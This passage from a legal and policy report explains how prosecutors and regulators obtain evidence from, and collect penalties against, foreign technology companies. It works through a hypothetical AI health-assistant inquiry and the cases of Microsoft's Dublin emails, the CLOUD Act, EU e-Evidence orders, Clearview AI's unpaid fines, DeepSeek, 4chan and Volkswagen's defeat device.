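Lawyers at the office check that the request complies with the treaty, that it contains enough detail to find the evidence, that no ground for refusal applies, and that the facts meet the American legal standard. If something is missing, they write back to the French ministry and wait for an answer.

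The standard depends on the type of evidence. This table applies the Justice Department's examples to the health assistant.

| Evidence | What the American authorities need | What the request must show |
|---|---|---|
| Content of messages, from the company that provides the email or chat service | Search warrant | Probable cause, and a crime in both countries |
| Who owned an account and when they used it | Court order | Specific facts showing that the data are relevant and material |
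| Test results and other business records | Subpoena | Relevance |
| Compulsory interview with an engineer | Subpoena | Relevance |
| Voluntary interview with an engineer | No court involvement | Relevance |

Probable cause comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits searches. The request must contain trustworthy information that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe that evidence of a crime is in the place to be searched. Relevance is a much lower standard, so the French prosecutor can obtain the company's test results more easily than the contents of an engineer's private email account.

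Since 2009, the Office of International Affairs has been able to apply directly to a federal court in Washington. Before that, it had to send each request to prosecutors in the district where the evidence was held. If a request requires a warrant for an internet company's data, an FBI agent swears to the facts and serves the warrant. FBI contractors then remove whatever the warrant does not cover. The Office of International Affairs sends the rest to the French ministry, which passes it to the prosecutor.

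### Where a request stalls

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021) is the best account of the delays. Before reforms began in 2015, American lawyers gave foreign requests the lowest priority, and some waited for years. In 2013 Latvia's prosecutor general held a press conference to complain about the wait. That year a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that requests took about ten months on average.

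Many requests stall because they don't establish probable cause. Staff told the auditors that foreign prosecutors often assume an American lawyer can order a company to produce documents without going to court, and so leave out the facts a judge needs. Even requests from experienced partners often needed at least one more round of questions. Training could have reduced the problem, but the office had too few people to offer much.

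Staffing problems also caused delays. The Office of International Affairs considered 120 to 150 cases a manageable load for one lawyer, but in April 2021, 27 of the 28 lawyers on the two teams handling foreign requests had more than 150. From the middle of the 2018 financial year to the end of the 2020 financial year, the office hired 80 people and lost 79. Its pending caseload fell from nearly 6,300 in early 2016 to about 3,800 in May 2018, then began to rise again.

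The reforms did speed up the FBI's part of the work. The bureau used to take 12 to 18 months on average to return results. After it set up a dedicated unit, it averaged about four months for each item in a request between December 2016 and May 2020.

A later estimate for the whole procedure is less encouraging. Information Age's *Australia fast-tracks access to US user data* (2025) quotes an Australian government spokesperson as saying that requests through the traditional channels "regularly take longer than twelve months". That describes Australia's experience, and no comparable current average exists for France.

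### Grounds for refusal

A government can also refuse a request. Under Article 27 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention), a state may refuse if it considers the offence political, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. Many treaties between two countries contain similar grounds. The phrase "essential interests" is broad enough to cover most serious political objections, such as the US objection to helping France investigate X.

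A second ground for refusal is a lack of dual criminality, meaning that the conduct is not a crime in both countries. American law requires dual criminality for searches and for the content of messages. California also punishes involuntary manslaughter, so a request about the deaths in Lyon would probably meet this requirement. But a French charge of selling an AI system without the tests required by EU law might have no American counterpart.

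### Why regulators usually cannot use it

Mutual legal assistance serves criminal cases. Ofcom, Ireland's Data Protection Commission and the AI Office mostly enforce administrative law, so they cannot use it for an ordinary investigation. The 2003 mutual legal assistance agreement between the EU and the United States makes a narrow exception for administrative authorities that expect their case to lead to a prosecution, but this does not cover a regulator that plans only to impose a fine.

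Under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, a federal court may also order someone in its district to provide evidence for a foreign tribunal. In 2004 the Supreme Court decided that this could cover a competition case before the European Commission, in which the chip maker AMD wanted documents from its rival Intel to support its complaint. But the Commission told the Court that it did not want the documents, partly because it feared that companies would use American courts to avoid its own procedures. Judges have discretion to refuse, and the section does not provide a fast track.

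Regulators therefore depend mainly on their own legal demands, such as the AI Office's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, and have no foreign court to enforce those demands if a company refuses.

### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

The United States itself objected to the slowness of this procedure when it needed evidence held abroad. In December 2013 a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States, but the emails were on a server in Dublin. The company argued that an American warrant did not apply to them and that prosecutors should ask Ireland for help.

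The government replied that the warrant required an American company to retrieve data it controlled, which its staff could do without leaving the United States. The judge agreed, noting that the treaty route was slow and that the other state could refuse. Ireland told the appeal court that it would gladly consider a treaty request as quickly as possible.

In July 2016 the appeal court sided with Microsoft. It reasoned that Congress had not clearly stated that the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law behind the warrant, applied abroad. Because the Act protects the privacy of stored messages, the court focused on where the intrusion on the customer's privacy would happen, which was Dublin.

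The decision protected Irish sovereignty, but it was hard to apply to other companies. Google's systems at the time automatically moved parts of a file between countries, so investigators could not always tell which government to ask. Judges elsewhere in the United States refused to follow the ruling.

The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but before it ruled, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, on 23 March. Communications and cloud companies subject to American jurisdiction must now produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant, and in April the Court dismissed the case as moot.

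An American prosecutor investigating the health assistant could therefore demand the logs in Dublin from the parent company without involving Ireland. Europeans object that this exposes their data to a foreign government even when the servers are in Europe. Americans reply that a judge must still find probable cause before prosecutors can get the content of messages, and that the Budapest Convention already requires each member to be able to order people on its territory to produce data they control. These legal points are fair, but Irish officials still have no say over data held in Ireland.

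Bloomberg Law's *What Tech Companies Are Asking About the U.S.-U.K. Bilateral Data Sharing Agreement* (2020) explains that the CLOUD Act lets the United States make agreements with other governments. The Stored Communications Act normally forbids American providers to give the content of users' messages directly to foreign police, and an agreement lifts that ban.

### Four newer routes

Governments have created four alternatives to the traditional request, but only two operate so far. The comparison divides user data into subscriber information, which identifies an account's owner; traffic data, such as the time and destination of a message; and content.

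| Route | Status | Time limit | What it reaches | Who checks the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American agreements with the UK and Australia | In force since October 2022 and January 2024 | Set in each order | Users' data, including live interception | Independent reviewers and a central office in the requesting state |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Applies since 18 August 2026, except in Denmark | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Users' stored data | A judge or, for less sensitive data, a prosecutor; the second state in some content and traffic cases |
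| Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention | Four of five necessary ratifications by June 2026 | 30 days for a direct request to a company; 20 or 45 days once the other state orders disclosure | Mainly subscriber and traffic data | The requesting state, and the other state if it chooses |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Three of 40 necessary ratifications by December 2026 | No fixed limit for evidence | Electronic evidence of serious crimes | Authorities in the state that receives the request |

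### The British and Australian agreements

Under the agreements, British or Australian investigators send an order to an American provider through an office in their own government. American officials do not review each order. Orders must concern serious crime, meaning an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. They must identify a particular person, account or device and cannot collect data in bulk, as Covington's *U.S. and U.K. Sign CLOUD Act Agreement* (2019) explains. They may not target Americans or anyone in the United States.

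*First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025), by a former Google law enforcement director, reviews the Justice Department's first report on the agreement. By October 2024 the UK had sent 20,142 requests. All but 37 were made under its surveillance law, the Investigatory Powers Act, and most were for wiretaps. The UK credited the agreement with contributing to 368 arrests in the first half of 2024. Over two years the United States sent only 63 requests to British providers, which have few users outside the UK.

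The agreement has not shortened the queue of mutual legal assistance requests in the United States. Nearly all the British orders were for wiretaps, which foreign police cannot request through mutual legal assistance, so the orders added surveillance without replacing those requests. The UK also kept sending traditional requests at the same rate as before.

Australia has used its agreement much less. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 Annual Report 2024–25* (2026) counts 91 orders to American companies in the first year of use. The orders contributed to seven arrests, and two people were convicted in cases that used the evidence. Companies objected to two orders because they suspected the targets were Americans, and the police resolved both objections by providing more information. Information Age reports that some data arrived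 within three days.

These conditions would limit the agreements' use in the health assistant case. Police in Manchester could ask for a British user's conversations, but not for the emails of the American engineers who wrote the update. They also could not use the agreement if corporate manslaughter were the only offence under investigation, because British law punishes it only with a fine.

The main privacy objection is that the public knows little about how the UK uses this extensive access. Salgado complains that the Justice Department's report does not show how many of the wiretaps were useful or how many Americans' communications they captured. A second objection concerns encryption. The UK reportedly ordered Apple to weaken the protection of iPhone backups worldwide, and the agreement would have allowed British police to collect the unprotected data directly from Apple. After these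 reports, the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025) demanded the Justice Department's records on such orders.

The governments reply that safeguards are built in, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and UK Sign Landmark Cross-Border Data Access Agreement* (2019) promised independent judicial authorisation or oversight of every request. In *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits*, Salgado (2025) told Congress that lifting the ban on disclosure also serves American interests, because frustrated governments would otherwise pass harsher laws against American companies. The Apple dispute weakens that argument, since the UK had an agreement and apparently made the demand anyway. Salgado would keep the agreements but suspend or end them with any partner that imposes such laws, which seems better than abandoning a system that delivers evidence in days.

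### The EU's direct orders

Inside the EU, a prosecutor or judge in one member state can now send an order straight to a service provider in another. A regulation creates these orders, and a directive requires companies that offer services in the EU to name an office or representative there to receive them (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*, 2026). The orders apply wherever the company stores the data, and companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026).

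The French prosecutor could therefore ask a judge to order the Irish subsidiary to produce the dead patient's conversation within ten days. For content and most traffic data, such an order normally requires an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Involuntary manslaughter in France just meets that threshold, but negligently injuring someone usually carries at most two years, so an inquiry into the patients who survived might not qualify.

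It is also not entirely clear whether the regulation covers chatbots. It applies to services that let users communicate with one another, and to services that store or process data for users if storage is "a defining component". A chatbot that saves past conversations may fall into the second group, but a company could argue that it mainly answers questions. No court has had time to settle the matter.

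Critics worry most about the loss of a second check. ComplexDiscovery's *Seven days out* (2026) notes that nobody in the provider's country reviews a demand for subscriber data before it reaches the provider. The safeguards are stronger for sensitive data. A judge must approve orders for content, and the issuing state must notify the provider's state unless the crime and the suspect are both local to the issuing state. The notified state then has ten days to object, for example because the order would violate fundamental rights. Giving subscriber data less protection is reasonable, though a subscriber's name alone can expose a journalist's source or a political opponent.

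American companies may face foreign orders that conflict with American law. The Stored Communications Act still bars an American provider from giving message content to French police, because the EU has no CLOUD Act agreement. The provider can raise the conflict, and a court in the issuing state then decides whether to uphold the order. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Digital Evidence in Europe* urges the EU and the United States to restart negotiations on an agreement.

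The system has also started unevenly. In March 2026 the European Commission began proceedings against 22 member states that had not reported that they had fully put the directive into national law, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026). Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) still found significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries when the regulation began to apply.

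### The two cybercrime conventions

The Budapest Convention dates from 2001 and had 82 members by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Although its formal name is the Convention on Cybercrime, its rules on cooperation cover electronic evidence of any crime, including manslaughter. France, Brazil and the United States are members. Ireland has signed but not ratified it, and Kenya has been invited to join.

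The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2022, would let investigators ask a foreign provider directly for subscriber information. Member states would also have to act faster on each other's orders and cooperate quickly in emergencies. Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia had ratified it by June 2026, one short of the five ratifications it needs to take effect. The United States has signed but not ratified it. Even in force, the protocol would mostly help investigators identify users, such as a fraudster, and would not help them learn why an AI system gave dangerous advice.

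The UN Convention against Cybercrime is meant to include every country. It had 96 signatories on 4 December, but only three had ratified it (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The United States has not signed, and unless it does, the convention would be of little use against most leading AI developers, which are American.

The convention provides for sharing electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups object that some governments impose such sentences for criticising officials, and could ask other states to help collect the critics' messages. Supporters reply that a state may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or if it has good reason to believe the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. These grounds for refusal protect people whose data are in a country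 that respects such rights, but do much less for a dissident whose data are in a state friendly to the requesting government.

Russia and China already want to extend the UN Cybercrime Convention through a protocol. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise the intentional spread of false information with AI, and a broader Russian draft that adds extremism and new surveillance powers. The EU, the UK, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in the convention before adding offences. Anjum and Abdalla note that the existing text already covers crimes committed with new technologies, including AI. UN members will discuss a protocol in January 2027. Adding vague speech offences would probably make democratic states less willing to ratify the convention, even for use in uncontroversial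 cases.

### What an AI inquiry needs

Most of the new routes are meant for cases where a user is the suspect and the company only holds the user's data. After an AI incident, the company may be the suspect, and its own records are the most important evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | Routes to an American developer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of conversations or an agent's actions | What the system did, and to whom | Mutual legal assistance; CLOUD Act agreements for named accounts; e-Evidence, if the service qualifies |
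| The model version in use | Whether the fault recurs under testing | Mutual legal assistance |
| System instructions, the text a developer gives the model before each conversation | Whether the developer told it to behave that way | Mutual legal assistance |
| Test results | What the company knew before release | Mutual legal assistance |
| Staff messages | Who raised concerns, and who overruled them | Mutual legal assistance |

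A developer can also hand over its own records voluntarily. The Stored Communications Act protects users' messages but does not stop a company from giving a French prosecutor its test results or system instructions, though privacy law and trade secrets may make this harder. According to Eurojust's *Factsheet on the Status of Electronic Evidence* (2025), the average success rate of direct EU requests for user data from a number of providers rose from 58% in 2018 to 76% in 2024. But those providers were mostly helping police investigate other people, so a developer under suspicion may be much less helpful.

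If the developer refuses, a subpoena is probably the best way to get test results and system instructions, because investigators only have to show relevance. They may also need a subpoena for staff messages if the employer holds them. To get the messages from the company that hosts the employer's email, they generally need a warrant, which requires probable cause.

Obtaining the model itself would be the hardest step, and even with a copy, the French experts might lack the software or computing power to run it. The Justice Department advises foreign authorities not to use legal assistance requests to obtain technical help with evidence they already have. None of the newer routes provides for a supervised test on the company's own machines. A joint investigation team like the one for flight MH17 could arrange one, if the United States agreed to join.

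### What disappears while the request is waiting

Companies routinely delete data, often for good privacy reasons. OpenAI, for example, normally erases a conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it. If the health assistant's developer did the same, a patient's deleted conversation would be gone long before a request that took twelve months was answered. Some staff messages disappear even sooner. In 2023 a federal judge in California found that Google, while being sued by the games company Epic, had failed to preserve employees' chats, many of which vanished after 24 hours.

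The other items are easily lost even when no one means to hide them. An engineer can rewrite the system instructions in minutes and keep no copy. A company may replace a faulty model within hours to protect users, then delete the old version to free storage. Later tests on the new version would show that the assistant now gives safe advice, but not why its earlier advice killed people. Investigators need the original instructions and settings as well as the model, because the same model can behave very differently under different instructions.

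Preservation orders deal with this problem by requiring a company to keep data while investigators seek permission to see it. Under Article 29 of the Budapest Convention, France can ask the United States to have specified data preserved, using contact points that operate around the clock. The company must keep the data for at least 60 days, to give France time to send the full request, and then until the United States decides on it. Ireland has not ratified the convention, so Article 29 does not cover the Dublin logs. If the chatbot falls within the regulation, France can use an EU preservation order to protect those logs for 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

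A request under these tools must specify the data, and it cannot recover what the company has already deleted or never recorded. The tools are also part of criminal procedure, so a regulator must rely on whatever preservation powers its own law provides.

An order to preserve everything can also compromise users' privacy. In May 2025 a New York judge in the New York Times' copyright case told OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises, and its obligation to keep collecting new logs ended that September. For the health assistant, investigators could make a narrower request, covering the model, its instructions and test records in full, but only the conversations that mention blood thinners. They would have to send it within days, so a prosecutor would already need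 to know that the deaths in Lyon are connected to an AI system.

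## Clearview AI: collecting fines from a company abroad

A regulator that imposes a fine still has to collect it. If the company has no staff, property or customers in the regulator's country, it may not pay. Privacy regulators in at least seven countries have found that Clearview AI, an American face-search company, broke their laws. The European regulators have imposed about €105 million in penalties, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of that money.

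### A search engine for faces

Clearview sells police forces and security agencies a way to identify a stranger from a photograph. The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a British appeal judgment, describes how it works. Programs called crawlers visit public web pages and copy the photographs, along with the page's address, any caption and the name on the social media profile. Software discards pictures without a face. It turns each remaining face into a vector, a long list of numbers that describes its features, and stores similar vectors close together to speed up searches. When an officer uploads a picture, the system returns up to 120 similar faces with links to the pages they came from. Those pages often reveal a person's job, friends and home town.

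People can end up in Clearview's database without signing up. A wedding photograph on a friend's public profile is enough, and the crawlers collect photographs regardless of where the people in them live. Some of the crawlers also ignore websites' instructions to keep out, although a password stops them. The privacy group noyb reported in *€ 20 Mio Fine for Clearview AI in Italy* that Clearview claimed more than 10 billion images and wanted 100 billion, enough to make almost everyone in the world identifiable. By September 2024 the company was advertising more than 50 billion, according to Fortune (2024).

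When the British regulator acted in 2022, Clearview had clients in the United States, Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic. Police in Panama could therefore find a woman in Milan without any part of the search taking place in Italy.

### Seven countries' decisions

Clearview has no establishment in the EU, so the one-stop shop that gave Ireland the lead on X did not apply. Four EU regulators fined it separately over the same database, each for people in its own territory.

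| Country | Decision | Penalty | Legal basis | What Clearview did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Joint findings, February 2021; orders by three provinces, December 2021 | No fine; told to stop and delete | Federal and provincial privacy laws | Had already left the market in 2020; contested the orders in court |
| Australia | October 2021 | No fine; told to stop and delete | Privacy Act 1988 | Challenged the decision, then dropped the case |
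| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million, ban and deletion order | GDPR | No public sign of payment |
| United Kingdom | 18 May 2022 | £7,552,800 and deletion order | GDPR and its British version | Still contesting it in court |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million, ban and deletion order | GDPR | No public sign of payment |
| France | 17 October 2022; 13 April 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for ignoring the first order | GDPR | Sent no proof of compliance; reportedly did not pay |
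| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more for continuing | GDPR | Called the decision unenforceable |

The European decisions agree that a face vector is biometric data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than an ordinary photograph, and that Clearview had no legal basis for collecting it. Several regulators also found that Clearview had not properly told people that it held their data or answered their requests to see it.

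France's regulator gave Clearview two months to comply and then added €5.2 million to its original fine, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). CPO Magazine's *Overdue Data Protection Fine for Clearview AI Facial Recognition Software* reports that Clearview had not paid the original fine either. The Dutch regulator treated the company's persistence after these earlier sanctions as a sign of intent, according to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024). Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision and so lost its right to appeal. Its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, told the Associated Press that the decision was "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024).

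Australia's privacy commissioner announced in August 2024 that further action against Clearview was not warranted, without establishing that the company had deleted Australians' pictures.

### Does British law apply at all?

Clearview contested its fine in Britain, and the case has spent more than four years on the preliminary question of whether the GDPR applies to the company. The GDPR covers a company outside Europe if its use of personal data is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in Europe. It does not cover activities "outside the scope of Union law", and Britain kept that exception when it left the EU.

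In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The tribunal accepted most of the ICO's argument, including that the database contained people in Britain and that police were monitoring behaviour when they used it to find out where someone was, whom they knew or whether they had been arrested. It also accepted that Clearview's work was closely connected with that monitoring. But Clearview gave unchallenged evidence that all its clients were foreign law enforcement or security bodies and their contractors. The EU has no power over what foreign governments do, so the tribunal concluded that Clearview's work for them was also outside the scope of data protection law.

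Under the ruling, a private company could collect images of the faces of everyone in Britain and avoid British privacy law as long as it sold the results only to foreign police. Yet the same tribunal had refused to let companies escape the law by having one firm collect the data and another do the monitoring.

Three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision in October 2025. They held that the exception concerns only powers that EU member states kept for themselves. They compared the EU to a members' club, whose rules would be unlikely to include a clause about non-members. International law protects foreign states, and sometimes companies acting as their agents, but Clearview had said it was nobody's agent and stressed its independence from its clients.

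Clearview's best argument was that a British deletion order would shrink the collection that Mexican or American police can search, which its barrister called regulating foreign states through the back door. The judges replied that Clearview and its clients do separate jobs, one after the other, like the parties to any other exchange of electronic data. Clearview had also accepted that foreign police could do their work without its service. The judges' answer is legally sound, but the order would still affect police abroad in practice.

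The judges went further than the lower tribunal by holding that Clearview itself monitors behaviour, because it gathers and sorts the information so that somebody can use it later. They compared it with a security camera, which can monitor people as soon as it starts recording, even if nobody ever watches the footage.

Clearview got permission in December 2025 to take its case to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The court heard the appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had not published a judgment by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists the three questions in the appeal, based on the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator. The questions are whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its work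 is related to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. Privacy International argues that the whole appeal fails if Clearview loses on the first question.

Clearview also says that an order to delete data could end its business, as Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. That may be true, because the company estimated in 2022 that only about 2% of its images carried data on where they were taken. Without that data, it would struggle to pick out the British faces unless it first learned more about everyone in its database.

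If the ICO wins, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to consider whether Clearview broke the law or whether the fine was the right size. These proceedings concern Britain's power to make rules for Clearview. Collecting the fine depends on Britain's power to enforce those rules, and it has hardly begun enforcement.

### Why American courts will not collect the fine

A Dutch regulator cannot send bailiffs to Clearview's office in New York. It would have to ask an American court, and courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the US Supreme Court in 1825 that "The courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Court said that whether a law is penal depends on whether it punishes a wrong against the public or compensates a private person. A regulator's fine, which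 goes to the state, is a penalty under that test. New York's statute on foreign money judgments also excludes taxes, fines and other penalties. Victims who win compensation in a foreign civil court have a better chance of collecting in New York.

The rule has good reasons behind it. A fine expresses a state's public policy, and a foreign judge who enforced it would have to either approve that policy or examine it and perhaps insult the government that imposed it. Without the rule, a government that fines its critics could pursue them through the courts of any country they fled to. States can still agree on exceptions. EU members agreed in 2005 to collect some of each other's criminal fines, but neither the EU nor the United Kingdom has such an agreement with the United States for privacy fines.

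A regulator that cannot collect a fine abroad is left with whatever the company owns in the regulator's country. Clearview is a Delaware corporation with no British presence, and TechCentral.ie judged it highly unlikely that a company without a European office would pay the Dutch fine. A large multinational pays because the regulator could otherwise seize its bank accounts and because it wants to keep its customers. Clearview had no clients in Britain or the EU by the time of the British tribunal's first hearing, so paying would have cost it millions without protecting any sales there.

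### What Illinois obtained

Since 2008, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act has required companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue it for $1,000, or for $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, sued Clearview under the act in a Chicago court in 2020.

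Clearview argued that the First Amendment protected its collection and analysis of public photographs. The judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, and the parties settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States and, for five years, not to sell to any entity in Illinois, including the police.

The British tribunal found that Clearview had also blocked searches of photographs located in Illinois, and had stopped making face vectors from images whose data pointed to the state or whose web addresses contained words such as "Chicago". These filters are crude, and because so few pictures carry a location, many Illinois residents must still be in the database. European regulators asked for much the same thing for their own residents, but they have no evidence that Clearview applied even these filters for them.

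Clearview could ignore a European fine with little consequence beyond bad publicity, but it could not ignore the Chicago court. Other American states must enforce an Illinois judgment, so if Clearview had lost, the plaintiffs could have collected from its bank in New York. Illinois law also set damages for each violation, and with millions of possible claimants, the total threatened the company's existence.

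Even American courts have found it hard to get money out of Clearview. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement of related class actions that gave victims a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million on a 2024 valuation, because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment. An appeal court threw out the deal in July 2026. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges objected that nobody representing the nationwide class had agreed to its "meager" benefits. *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that they also thought the deal's main purpose was to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large payment. The European penalties come to about half of the company's $225 million value on the same valuation, so even a regulator that could reach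 Clearview's accounts might not collect in full.

### What an affected state can still do

Penalising local customers has worked best. In February 2021 the Swedish privacy regulator fined Sweden's police authority 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview, and a police authority cannot ignore its own country's law. Canada's privacy commissioner found that the national police had broken the law by using it. The Dutch regulator warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview could expect heavy fines. British clients had made 721 trial searches by March 2020, but Clearview did not build a business in Britain.

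This closes a market but doesn't remove anyone's face from the database. It also depends on governments not wanting the product. The Library of Congress notes that Germany's governing parties proposed in 2024 to let the federal police search public images in a similar way, after journalists used a face-search tool to help find a fugitive.

Blocking Clearview in Italy does almost nothing to protect Italians, because the searches that harm them are run in other countries. A government could instead press the websites that Clearview copies from to prevent this copying. In 2023 twelve data protection authorities, including the British, Canadian and Australian ones, told social media companies that they had to protect public profiles from mass copying. Requiring a password to view pages stops Clearview's crawlers, but it also makes the web less open to everyone else.

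App stores can remove a product from most phones in a country within a day. Apple disabled Clearview's developer account in February 2020 because the company had broken Apple's rules by giving police an app meant only for a firm's employees. Clients could still use Clearview through a web browser.

A company outside the EU that falls under the GDPR must normally appoint a representative inside it, whom regulators and the public can contact. Clearview never did. Italy, Greece and the Netherlands each counted this as a further breach, and the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022) records that Italy ordered the company to appoint one. This duty is effective mainly with companies that already intend to obey the law. Even when a company has a representative, regulators may not be able to collect a fine from them, since the High Court in London held in 2021 that a GDPR representative is not liable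 for the company's breaches. Newer laws are stricter, and the EU's Digital Services Act allows regulators to hold the representative liable.

Brazil's case against X shows what it takes to enforce a requirement to name a legal representative. X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 during a dispute over orders to suspend accounts. A Supreme Court judge ordered it to name a representative, and when it did not, he had the service blocked in Brazil. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controls. By October, X had named a representative and paid about 28 million reais in fines, and the service had resumed. The judge had leverage because X had millions of users in Brazil and a related company had money there, while European regulators have neither kind of leverage over Clearview.

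Personal liability puts pressure on the people who run the company. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was looking into penalties for Clearview's directors. Its chairman argued that directors are liable if they know of a violation, could stop it and choose not to, according to Biometric Update. A fine on a director in New York is no easier to collect than a fine on the company, but a director who travels to Europe may face enforcement there.

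In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. A criminal case allows Austrian authorities to request mutual legal assistance and issue European arrest warrants. But an American court would be unlikely to extradite anyone for building a database that is lawful in most of the United States. The most likely effect is that some executives will avoid Europe, as Musk avoided Paris.

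### DeepSeek in Italy and 4chan in Britain

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese AI company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and whether it stored them in China. The next day the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

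DeepSeek's app disappeared from the stores within two days, and no court had to enforce anything in China. But people who already had the app could keep it, and the website still worked for many visitors. In June, Berlin's regulator also went through the stores, reporting the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. That left two American companies to judge whether a Chinese one had broken German law. DeepSeek was more willing to talk to another Italian body, the competition authority, which closed its case after the company offered clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up. Unlike Clearview, DeepSeek has users in Italy whom it might lose.

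Ofcom has had less success with 4chan, an American message board where people post anonymously. In 2025 it demanded the site's assessment of the risk that British users would encounter illegal content. 4chan did not provide the assessment, and in October Ofcom fined the site £20,000, plus £100 a day. 4chan's lawyers said that it would not pay. 4chan and another forum had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that the demands violated the First Amendment and had no force in the United States. Ofcom answered that, as a foreign public body, it was immune from the suit. In March 2026 Ofcom imposed further fines of more than £500,000.

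The fines have mainly built up a record. The law aims to protect people in Britain who visit 4chan, so a court-ordered block would achieve most of that aim. Some smaller file-sharing sites that Ofcom was investigating have blocked British visitors themselves. 4chan would lose readers if it were blocked, so a block is a more serious threat to it than the fine.

### Splitting the internet and exporting speech rules

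Critics of these tools say that blocks and store removals divide the internet along national lines, and that democracies that build blocking systems make them seem acceptable elsewhere. Blocks also hit the wrong targets. In October 2024, Italy's system against pirated football broadcasts cut Italians off from part of Google Drive for several hours. Critics also worry that a company may find it cheaper to apply the strictest country's rules everywhere, so that Americans end up reading what a British regulator thinks suitable. The US government shares this worry, as its support for X against the European Commission shows.

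Blocking a service only within one country splits the internet, but avoiding that split with a single worldwide rule would impose one country's law on people elsewhere. Courts can limit the damage from blocking by ordering it only after a company has refused to answer, and by restricting the order to a single service. Ofcom answers the complaint that it imposes British law on other countries by saying, as it did with Grok, that its rules apply only in Britain.

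That reply is weaker in Clearview's case, because a photograph the company deletes to satisfy Italy also becomes unavailable to American police. But the dispute is hardly about foreign speech rules. An American judge let a very similar claim go ahead under Illinois law, and people in Illinois got some of what the Italians had asked for.

Courts' refusal to enforce foreign penalties is the main protection against one country imposing its speech rules on people in another. It lets 4chan's American owners ignore Ofcom, and lets Clearview ignore the Dutch regulator. A treaty that made American courts collect European privacy fines would have to list exactly which offences it covered. Otherwise, the same courts might have to collect a fine from an exile for insulting a president.

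## Volkswagen's emissions software: compensation and punishment in many courts

American courts will not collect a Dutch regulator's fine, but they often enforce a foreign judgment that compensates a victim. Private lawsuits are therefore the other main way to make a foreign company pay. The software Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests is the closest precedent for one piece of software causing losses in many countries. Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025* puts the number of cars with the engine concerned at roughly eleven million. Since the cheating was discovered in 2015, some owners have received thousands of dollars, while others are still waiting for a court to hear their case.

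Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine reduces these emissions. Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato (2024), described how Volkswagen's software ran this process in two modes. The software switched to the cleaner mode when it recognised the official laboratory test, in which a car on rollers repeats a fixed pattern of speeds. On the road it used the other mode, and the car polluted more. Lawyers call such a function a defeat device.

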